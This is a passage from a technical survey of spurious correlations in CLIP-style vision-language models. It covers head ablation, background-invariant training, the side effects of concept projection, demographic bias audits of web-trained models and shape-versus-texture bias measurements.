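$$\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{z}_0+\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{m}_{\ell}+\sum_{\ell,h,t}\mathbf{c}_{\ell,h,t},$$

where $\mathbf{z}_0$ is the contribution of the initial class token, $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ that of the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{c}_{\ell,h,t}$ what head $h$ in that layer copies from token $t$. The TextSpan algorithm then finds the text descriptions that best fit each head's output. If most of a head's descriptions name places, the head probably encodes location. Ablating such heads should remove the background's influence on a task like Waterbirds, much as switching off text-reading heads weakens typographic attacks.

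The usual ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many images. The embedding keeps its usual size and position but no longer varies with whatever the head detects. This removes more than a projection, which deletes one direction from the whole embedding. Ablation deletes everything the head contributes to the differences between images, including features that nobody named.

Ablating a head is safe only if the head encodes a single feature. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) found that a component may encode several features, such as shape, colour or location, and that a feature may depend on several components. They therefore score how important each component is for a given feature and ablate those with high scores, instead of giving each component a single label.

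CLIP may also be more sensitive to ablation than classifiers trained on labels. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated whole layers from the last one backwards, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy quickly fell to zero. Models trained on ImageNet lost accuracy more slowly and reached zero only after losing more than half of their layers, probably because they encode the same features in several layers. Removing a handful of CLIP's heads is a much smaller change than removing whole layers, but CLIP may have little redundancy to compensate if a removed head also served another function.

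Text labels are also less reliable outside CLIP. To label the components of a model without a text encoder, the team learned linear maps from each component's output into CLIP's space. For DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, only 18.5% of the top ten descriptions matched those taken directly from the model's own classifier. With a simpler approach that used one shared map, 8% matched.

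### Detecting cues by name and fine-tuning

Instead of asking which cues a model might use, one can check which objects its accuracy depends on. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, run an object detector that accepts arbitrary names over the images of a class. For each detected object $s$, they compute

$$\delta(s)=\text{accuracy when } s \text{ is present}-\text{accuracy when } s \text{ is absent}$$

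and rank the objects by this gap. A person then decides which of them are spurious. This step is necessary because a large gap may come from a feature that belongs to the class, such as the yellow colour of many taxis. The table lists cues that this procedure found for CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Associated object | Accuracy gap (points) | Class | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 62.1 | baby pacifier | water bottle |
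| Can | 45.2 | can opener | letter opener |
| Hand | 18.5 | eraser | pencil case |
| Ring | 15.2 | whistle | padlock |
| Pencil | 8.4 | pencil sharpener | pencil case |

CLIP recognises baby pacifiers much less often when there is no baby in the picture. The paper gives this gap as 62.1, 69.1 and 69.2 points in different places. Some of the gap may have other causes, since photographs of a pacifier alone could differ in size or angle from those with a baby. On CelebA, CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men, so the team left that dataset out.

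To weaken a cue, Yang and colleagues fine-tune CLIP with extra loss terms, each of the form

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'}e^{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q}e^{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_q/\tau}},$$

where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is an embedding, the $\mathbf{b}_p$ are embeddings from the same group, the $\mathbf{b}_q$ are embeddings from other groups and $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss pulls members of a group together and pushes other groups away. Two terms group the images and the text templates by class. Another groups either the images or the templates by spurious attribute as well. The version for templates needs only the name of the attribute, while the one for images needs to know which images contain it. Both encoders stay frozen, and only the layers that project into the shared space change.

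The table shows Waterbirds results as average / worst-group accuracy, in percent. Ordinary training minimises the classification loss, while Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, which requires group labels.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 90.8 / 44.9 | 88.5 / 34.0 |
| Ordinary training on labels | 93.5 / 54.4 | 96.8 / 58.1 |
| Group DRO | 83.3 / 73.7 | 94.1 / 90.8 |
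| Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | 81.3 / 77.1 | 97.2 / 89.7 |
| Extra terms, attribute in text | 84.7 / 77.5 | 97.1 / 89.7 |
| Extra terms, attribute in images | 83.2 / 77.5 | 96.9 / 90.5 |

The abstract reports that the method beats ordinary training by 23 and 32 points in worst-group accuracy. Nearly all of this gain comes from fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, using captions made from the class names, and the extra terms add at most 0.8 points. All the models also had help from group labels, because the team used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training.

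The results are similar for telling baby pacifiers from water bottles. Fine-tuning with the method raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%, but so did ordinary training. The test set has only 50 images per class, too few to show a small difference between the two.

The extra terms improved the heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the prediction more. The team scored how well these maps overlap with the bird (higher is better). For the worst group with ResNet-50, the score was 0.128 after fine-tuning with CLIP's loss and 0.499 or 0.587 with the extra terms. For the larger model, the score barely changed (0.697 against 0.711 and 0.709). Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the model is right for the right reasons, but acknowledge that such maps may not match the model's attention exactly.

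### Training the background out

All these methods assume that the background occupies its own part of the embedding. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this by pasting 300,000 objects onto random backgrounds. They measured the cosine similarity between each picture's embedding and the sum of the separate embeddings of its object and background. With ViT-B/16 encoders, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

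Language-supervised models thus seem to store the background more separately than the others do, which makes it easier to subtract but also keeps it available as a shortcut. However, Zaazou and Thomas note that embeddings of natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the space. Any two vectors in a narrow cone have a high cosine similarity, so some of the difference between models could reflect the width of the cone rather than how well object and background add up.

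Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), uses this structure without naming any background. They paste an object onto $K$ random backgrounds, embed each picture with the original encoder and average the results:

$$\mathbf{a}\approx\mathbf{v}_{\text{object}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{v}_{\text{background}}^{(k)}.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same average for every object, so it carries no information about the class. The encoder is then trained to produce the anchor vector $\mathbf{a}$ for the same object on any new background. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent. The linear probes learned from images in which every bird was on its usual background.

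| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original encoder | 74.5 / 51.3 | 72.4 / 50.9 |
| Zero-shot, RoboShot | 76.3 / 58.0 | 74.7 / 54.8 |
| Zero-shot, BAP | 87.3 / 72.1 | 88.7 / 59.1 |
| Linear probe, original encoder | 62.4 / 24.5 | 63.2 / 21.9 |
| Linear probe, control | 86.7 / 71.4 | 88.9 / 76.8 |
| Linear probe, BAP | 94.2 / 91.8 | 95.6 / 92.7 |

The paper's main result, a worst-group accuracy above 90%, requires a linear probe trained on labels. In the zero-shot setting, BAP reaches 72.1% with CLIP and only 59.1% with SigLIP 2. RoboShot gains 6.7 and 3.9 points in this paper, far less than the 26.5 points for CLIP's ViT-B/32 in RoboShot's original paper.

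BAP's training pictures come from the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds, which gives it an advantage. The control used the same pictures plus class labels, but its worst-group accuracy with CLIP was still about 20 points lower than BAP's, so the overlap doesn't fully explain BAP's results. On real photographs of two pairs of bird species from CounterAnimal, BAP also raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders.

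The anchors were essential. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with one arbitrary vector per class, the encoder still reached 90.2% accuracy in the worst group on artificial pictures but only 11.7% on a real-world test. Training an encoder to ignore backgrounds is easy, but it also has to keep everything else it has learned about objects. BAP still reduces the encoder's ability to recognise backgrounds, and it works only for cues that occupy a separate area of the image, so it can't remove gender from photographs of faces in CelebA.

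### Side effects of removing a concept

Removing a direction changes every embedding that has a component along it, even when the image doesn't contain the concept. *SwordBench* measures this as collateral damage, the change in accuracy on images without the concept after projecting out the concept's direction. It derives these directions from labelled images, up to 500 with the concept and 500 without, and uses a small trained network for the final classification. Its results therefore apply to the projection step, not to the quality of text prompts.

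For images with an artificial watermark, the benchmark also measures the fraction of the accuracy loss that remains after projection. A value of 0 means that projection brings accuracy back to its level on clean images, and 1 means that it doesn't help. The table compares four ways of estimating the direction.

| Method | Change in accuracy, faces without the concept | Change in accuracy, skin lesions without the concept | Damage left, husky watermark on cats | Damage left, church watermark on goldfish |
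|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 9.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Main axis of paired differences | 2.77 | 9.96 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The first two columns are percentage points for DINOv2, and the last two are shares for SigLIP. When the task was to tell men from women in face images, projecting out the difference of means lowered performance by 15.3 points on average over 39 attributes, while projecting out the support vector machine's direction barely lowered it. Attributes such as hairstyle and make-up occur together, so a difference of means for one of them also contains the others. The cosine similarity between an attribute's direction and the most similar direction of another attribute averaged 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.17 for the support vector machine.

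Directions with few side effects also removed less of the watermark. The support vector machine left 39 to 69% of the damage, while the difference of means left 11 to 19%. Because RoboShot's directions are also differences, though between phrases instead of sets of photographs, they could have a similar problem with cues that usually occur together.

Linear methods largely fail to remove some cues. For images with added shot noise or glass blur, no method tested on SigLIP recovered more than about a fifth of the lost accuracy, even though most could detect the corruption perfectly. Subtracting one direction therefore may not undo a concept's effects, even when the concept can be read from the embedding.

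*SwordBench* also treats Waterbirds as a low-quality dataset for this purpose, because its land and water directions are opposites. One projection can remove both, which probably makes Waterbirds easier than problems with many unrelated backgrounds.

### Cues that a prompt can miss

CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, but a word and an image of the same concept get different embeddings. Adila and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of words such as "green" and "square" with its embeddings of images of those concepts and found cosine similarities of only 0.21 to 0.24 (angles of 76 to 78 degrees). Training requires only that an image lie closer to its own caption than to other captions. Subtracting one phrase's embedding from another's cancels much of what all texts have in common, but the result may still point in a different direction from the difference between the corresponding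 image embeddings. Projecting out that direction is then like projecting out the badly estimated axis in the two-axis example.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) removes text directions for a different reason. It argues that image embeddings in multimodal chat models contain statistical bias from text, which leads the models to describe things that aren't there. Its remedy centres the image embedding on the average text embedding, finds the part that lies along the main directions of variation in text, and subtracts it:

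$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-UU^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m}),$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the average text embedding and the columns of $U$ are those directions. Nobody has to name a cue, but the method assumes that these directions carry bias and little useful content. Since language also describes what is really in an image, that assumption needs testing for each task.

Prompts also can't cover cues that nobody thinks of. People write about waterbirds appearing over water, so a language model can suggest that cue. It is unlikely to suggest compression settings or camera types, which Stojnić and colleagues showed can also influence a model. The detector used by Yang and colleagues searches a long list of object names, so it would miss lighting, image style and anything else that isn't an object.

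*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids naming the cue. The method trains CLIP's last layer on class labels and collects the training images it still gets wrong, which probably include many in which the cue doesn't match the class. It then adjusts the layer to move these images' embeddings towards the average of their own class and away from the averages of other classes. This needs no group information but does need labelled images for the task, so it lacks the main advantage of a text prompt.

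Entangled cues are even harder to remove, because a precise description doesn't help if the class and the cue share a direction. ALIGN's text space mixes background and bird, and in CelebA the cue is part of the same face as the hair. Yang and colleagues' taxi example raises a related problem. Removing "yellow" should help a model recognise taxis of other colours, but it also takes away useful evidence wherever most taxis are yellow.

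## Demographic and cultural associations learned from web data

CLIP learns to associate words with groups of people the same way it learns to associate polar bears with snow. Web captions use some words far more often for some groups than for others, and photographs of people usually contain visible cues to gender, age and ethnicity. When someone uses the model to label people, these associations can produce insulting or falsely accusatory labels.

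### From caption counts to similarity scores

If the wrong captions in a training batch are random draws from the whole dataset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that caption $u_i$ belongs to image $v$:

$$\frac{p(u_i\mid v)/p(u_i)}{\sum_j p(u_j\mid v)/p(u_j)}.$$

CLIP estimates this probability from $e^{\alpha s}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\alpha$ the scale, so the loss is lowest when

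$$\alpha\,s(v,u)=\log\frac{p(u\mid v)}{p(u)}+\text{constant}.$$

The similarity then measures how much more often a caption occurs with an image than it does in general. A real encoder only approximates this. It also gives similar images similar embeddings, so a word that often appears in captions for pictures of one group ends up closer to pictures of anyone who looks like a member of that group.

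Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in the dataset's images. They then compared each group's share of the images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words with its share of the whole dataset. The share of the crime-related images was 57% higher for men, 51% higher for Black people and 206% higher for people who looked Middle Eastern. It was 22% lower for White and East Asian people.

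By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two shares equals $p(u\mid v)/p(u)$ if one treats the crime-related captions as a single caption and each group as a single image. The ratio is 3.06 for Middle Eastern people and 0.78 for White people. At a scale of 100, an ideal model would place crime-related text closer to the first group by

$$\frac{\log(3.06/0.78)}{100}\approx 0.014.$$

This tiny difference in similarity multiplies the odds of a crime-related label, against a label unrelated to ethnicity, by 3.9.

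The counts have two weaknesses. First, a caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a police officer or an actor. Second, the ethnicity classifier learned from images whose captions contained related keywords, such as country names. If many of the photographs of the Middle East come from war reporting, the classifier may have learned to associate war scenes with the Middle Eastern label. Even two human annotators agreed only moderately on ethnicity (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

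The gender labels are more reliable, and the team used them to test whether caption counts predict CLIP's behaviour. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, they computed the share of women among images that show only men or only women and whose captions contain the word. They compared this share with the model's own lean:

$$d(c)=\frac{\mu_F(c)-\mu_M(c)}{\sigma(c)},$$

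where $\mu_F(c)$ and $\mu_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities to a set of images of women and a set of images of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities over both sets. A straight-line fit to the counts explained 57 to 71% of the variance in $d(c)$ between words, depending on the images used. That is the meaning of the paper's claim that co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias. It does not mean that balanced captions would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. For ethnicity the results were inconclusive, because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White.

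### Region and religion neurons

Some of these associations appear in the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP's image encoder. About 4% of the neurons they studied in RN50x4 respond mainly to a geographic region. Such a neuron may fire for country and city names, architecture, local clothing, wildlife, and faces of the region's most common ethnicity. It also fires for the region's location on an unlabelled world map.

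The team labelled more than 400 images that activated one such neuron, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags and country names activated it most. Medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly related to ethnicity. A face is weak evidence of a place, but far more photographs contain faces than flags. Any text that activates the same neuron therefore becomes slightly more similar, in the model's representation, to pictures of Black people, wherever they live.

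Some of the associations are derogatory. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In 2015, Google's photo app had labelled two Black people as gorillas.

One neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that the link did not depend on a single neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of words. They subtracted the average activation over 10,000 English words to remove what all such pictures share. "Muslims" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Terrorist", the highest of any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, but only because the encoder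 produces similar activations for all pictures of black text on white.

*MultiModal Bias* (2023) reports that images connected with different religions also form separate clusters in CLIP's embedding space. Separation alone is harmless, since churches and mosques look different. Goh and colleagues likewise warn that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't make a model prejudiced, and might even help it match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Researchers have to test the model's output to see whether the associations affect its labels.

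### The FairFace audit

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, ran such a test at OpenAI. Without further training, CLIP's ViT-L/14 model classified 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. The candidate labels were FairFace's 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows the percentage of images in each group that received an offensive label.

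| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people about twice as often as to the next most affected group. It gave crime-related labels most often to White people, contrary to the usual stereotype. This may be because captions rarely mention that somebody is White, which would make "White man" a weak match for a White man's face and let another label score higher. Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%).

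People under 20 received both kinds of offensive label more often than adults did. The team suspected that none of the 21 labels suited a child, so they added a "child" label. The share of people with an offensive label then fell from 29.5% to 14.7% among those aged 10 to 19, but hardly changed among those in their thirties (13.9% to 13.4%). The image embeddings were identical in both runs, so the added label caused the whole improvement. Developers choose the classes for a classifier trained on fixed labels, but any CLIP user can add a class such as "thief" or leave out one such as "child".

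The team also classified photographs of members of Congress. They all had the same job, so any difference in the occupations CLIP suggested for men and women had to come from the model. With a low probability threshold, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. At a higher threshold, the most likely labels for both were accurate ones such as "lawmaker".

### What happens with more data

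Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, tested whether a larger web dataset reduces such errors. They compared ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, using portraits of 597 people who had stated their race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt against a white background, so clothing and scenery can't explain a difference. The labels were "human being" and OpenAI's seven offensive labels. The table gives percentages.

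| Training data | Anyone labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dataset | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 | 75.3 |
| LAION-400M | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 | 73.9 |
| LAION-2B | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 | 75.4 |

The larger dataset raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. It also raised the rate at which the model labelled Black men criminals by 63 points. The low figures for "human being" are partly due to the test, because people rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". The model often had to choose the least bad of eight poor captions, so a small shift in similarity could change many answers.

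The captions changed much less. Birhane and colleagues used an automatic detector, which classed 0.298% of sampled LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of sampled LAION-2B captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive. The detector over-counts, since it also gave a joking T-shirt slogan a high score for targeted speech. Besides being larger, LAION-2B was built with a lower similarity threshold (0.28 instead of 0.30), and the model trained on it saw more than twice as many examples.

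*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on 14 models, found that the association between Black men and "criminal" grew with more training data in the larger models but weakened in the smaller ones. Al Sahili and Patras (2025), in *Size ≠ Fairness*, report that going from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs doubled the gender bias of OpenCLIP models. When model size and the amount of data were matched, OpenAI's data produced more gender bias and LAION's more racial bias. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), each of four multilingual CLIP models had a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline.

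Models trained on more data also learn subtler human prejudices. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the judgements of character that people make from faces alone. They found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more the structure of its judgements resembles that of humans.

Data selection can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The models in *DataComp* (2023), trained on filtered web images with blurred faces, labelled at most 0.1% of any FairFace subgroup as non-human, but they classified 17 to 21% of Black, Southeast Asian and East Asian men as women.

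### Whom similarity filtering removes

*Who's in and who's out?* measured how filtering with OpenAI's CLIP changes who appears in the data. Hong, Agnew and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's CommonPool, kept the 30% with the highest similarity, and compared pass rates across groups. According to a commercial face classifier, a sample of single-face images contained 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The surplus also grew, from about 26% to about 39%, when the team labelled gender with CLIP's own embeddings instead.

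The filter favoured English and the West. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample and 48% of them passed, raising English to about 57% of the filtered data. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Race didn't fit the same pattern, since images that CLIP associates with Black people passed most often and those it associates with Asian people least often.

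Filtering can also create an association without removing a group entirely. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed the filter more often if they mentioned men, while captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they mentioned women. For example, if 1,000 captions pair "career" with men and 1,000 pair it with women, pass rates of 40% and 30% leave 400 and 300 captions. A model trained on the filtered data can then learn a link between "career" and men that the original captions did not contain.

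### Newer audits

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examined image encoders that a text prompt can steer towards part of a picture. Crime-related prompts steered the released model towards Black faces, although none of the 2.27 million expressions used to train it contain "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist". The association must have come from the model's pretrained parts or spread from related words.

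Audits of chat models have to separate the effect of a person's face from the effect of everything else in the photograph. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edits only the facial features related to race and gender in real photographs, leaving clothing and background alone, so any change in the answer comes from the face. The paper also concludes that the choice of task strongly affects how much bias an audit finds, much as the "child" label did in 2021. Even a perfect edit can't show whether the bias came from the image encoder or from the language model, which learned its own associations from text.

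Al Sahili (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, found that remedies reduced the harm, but none removed it entirely. Chuang and colleagues' method of removing text-derived directions reduced gender skew most in the smaller OpenAI models, while other methods worked better on racial skew in OpenCLIP.

### World, captions or filter?

A link between a group and a word can reach the training data in three ways. It may be true of the world, it may come from what people choose to photograph and how they caption it, or it may come from filtering. Let $r$ be the number of times more often a word and a group occur together than they would by chance. Then

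$$\log r_{\text{train}}=\log r_{\text{world}}+\log\frac{r_{\text{web}}}{r_{\text{world}}}+\log\frac{r_{\text{train}}}{r_{\text{web}}},$$

where $r_{\text{web}}$ is the value in unfiltered captions. If a link is absent from the world ($r=1$), reaches 1.5 on the web and 1.8 after filtering, captions contributed a factor of 1.5 and the filter a factor of 1.2.

The filter's contribution is the easiest to measure because researchers can count the same image-text pairs before and after filtering. Hong and colleagues did this, so the changes they report are effects of the filter. They do not claim that CLIP rejects images because of a person's identity, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

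Estimating how much of an association comes from the captions rather than the world requires data from outside the web. For occupations, researchers have compared the output of image generators with employment statistics. No neutral figure exists for "criminal", since arrest records also reflect whom the police choose to stop. In LAION-400M, the link between South Asian men and kabaddi, a sport popular in the region, probably reflects the world. The link between Middle Eastern men and firearms may owe more to which events news photographers cover in the Middle East.

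The counts by Girrbach and colleagues can't settle such cases, because LAION-400M had already been filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. The 206% increase for Middle Eastern people combines all three terms. Repeating the count on the unfiltered pairs would isolate the filter's contribution.

In the tests on individual people, the members of Congress all had the same job and the people in the Chicago portraits all wore the same T-shirt, so labeling one group differently was an error even if the groups differ on average in the world. The training data for OpenAI's own models is not public, so outsiders can't estimate any of the three terms for those models, or tell whether the neuron for terrorism and Islam came from news captions or from OpenAI's search queries.

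## Shape, texture and human-like errors

Unlike a background or a written word, texture is part of the object. An elephant's skin, for example, is good evidence of an elephant. Texture becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it so heavily that it ignores the object's outline.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2018, two years before their paper on shortcut learning. A style-transfer program redraws one photograph with the surface pattern of another, which gives, for example, a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The test set has 1,280 such images from 16 broad classes, including bears, bottles and trucks. Researchers usually drop the 80 in which both cues belong to the same class. If a model names the shape's class on $n_s$ of the remaining images and the texture's class on $n_t$, then

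$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

A model that names the shape on 540 of the 1,200 images, the texture on 360 and something else on 300 has a shape bias of $540/900=60\%$, because the calculation leaves out the 300 other answers.

The result contradicted the idea that networks recognise objects much as people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias on these images of 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

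### Does language supervision help?

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares label-supervised and CLIP versions of two architectures, the vision transformer and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt. The table shows their shape bias in percent.

| Architecture and training | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, labels | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
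| Vision transformer, CLIP | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| ConvNeXt, labels | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |

At Base size, CLIP training adds about 7 points for the vision transformer and 12 for ConvNeXt. At Huge size, it adds 1.4 points for the vision transformer and 25.7 for ConvNeXt. The Base CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M and the larger ones on LAION-2B, so the CLIP rows mix the effect of size with that of data.

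Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models that had no language training, and found that the CLIP models generally had a stronger shape bias. Model size alone doesn't explain the gains. A CLIP ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54%, 9 points lower than the smaller ViT-B/32 trained on the same 80 million LAION pairs. Patch size may be part of the reason, because smaller patches preserve more surface detail. Among the Base models in the study, the one with 16-pixel patches scored 47.3% and the one with 32-pixel patches scored 57.5%.

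Tu and colleagues suspect that the shape bias comes from CLIP's objective of matching images with text. That objective may contribute, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong shape bias. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which Vishniakov and colleagues count among supervised models, reached a shape bias of 87%. Gavrikov and colleagues found no gain in shape bias for OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. The table gives the percentage of images on which each model in their results named the shape, the texture or neither, calculated from shape bias and accuracy.

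| Model | Shape bias | Named shape | Named texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 22 | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 21 | 15 | 57 | 28 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 45 | 29 | 35 | 36 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, CLIP | 60 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| The same CLIP model after fine-tuning on ImageNet | 32 | 27 | 56 | 17 |

ConvNeXt gained more from CLIP training than the vision transformer did, so convolution itself isn't the obstacle. The older ResNet design, OpenAI's training data or both may explain the difference.

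### Fine-tuning brings texture back

The last two rows of the table show how quickly fine-tuning on ImageNet labels can undo the gain. Fine-tuning hardly changed how often the model named one of the two cues, but it reversed which cue the model usually followed.

Tu and colleagues tested whether the ImageNet photographs or the training objective caused this. They fine-tuned two CLIP models on the same ImageNet images, once with the usual classification loss and once with a contrastive loss. The classification loss lowered the shape bias of ViT-B/32 from 57.5% to 40.1%, while the contrastive loss lowered it only to 56.1%. The shape bias of ViT-B/16 fell from 47.3% to 34.5% with the classification loss and to 44.8% with the contrastive loss. The images are probably not the main cause. Keeping the link between pictures and text seems to preserve the shape bias, although two models are a small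 sample.

CLIP models also tend to rely more on texture at higher input resolution. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with each pair differing in input resolution. The high-resolution model always had the lower shape bias, by 6 to 12 points, and was less accurate on ImageNet images redrawn in other styles. It was as accurate or slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would often mean picking the more texture-biased model. The effect may depend on the fine-tuning, because OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-L/14 has almost the same shape bias at 224 pixels (61.0%) as at 336 (61.5%).

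Shape bias also changes during CLIP's original training. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) examined saved versions of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from its random starting state to epoch 65. For each cue-conflict image, the model chose between the shape's class and the texture's class. Texture bias was strong in the first epochs and then declined, while zero-shot accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 kept rising. The model also became less sensitive to noise.

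As the model's texture bias declined, its agreement with human ratings of image quality peaked early and then fell, so a model can become more like people in one respect and less like them in another. The study follows one model and has no label-supervised network for comparison, so the decline in texture bias could be a general effect of long training. The correlation of −0.74 between accuracy and texture bias is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

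### Chat models and their prompts

Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to chat models from 2023 and early 2024 and asked which of 16 lettered options best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. Among the models that could do both tasks, the average was 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for short captions.

They conclude that chat models have a stronger shape bias than a plain vision encoder. This is true relative to a ResNet-50, but their comparison of 11 chat models with the models' own encoders gives the conclusion little support. Only four differed significantly from zero-shot classification with the same encoder. InstructBLIP was 7.4 points higher and the 13B LLaVA-1.5 was 4.2 points higher, while the 34B LLaVA-NeXT was 3.9 points lower and Emu2-Chat was 9.5 points lower. The language model can apparently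 move the bias a few points either way, while the encoder sets its approximate level.

Prompts can shift shape bias further, mostly towards texture. Gavrikov and colleagues had a second language model write prompts, then write new ones based on the resulting scores. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question, and these prompts moved it to between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. They ran the search on the test images, so the result shows that such prompts exist, but not how well they work on other images. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues asked participants to name the texture and ignore the shape, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

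Editing the image changes a model's shape bias much more than editing the prompt does. Adding noise, which destroys fine texture, raised InternVL-Chat's shape bias to 91.7%. Cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, which destroys the outline, lowered it to 6.1%. Both edits made the model less accurate overall.

### Measuring agreement on errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy, or the same shape bias, and still fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to capture this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to two lists that record only whether each answer was right or wrong. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on a share

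$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the images. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

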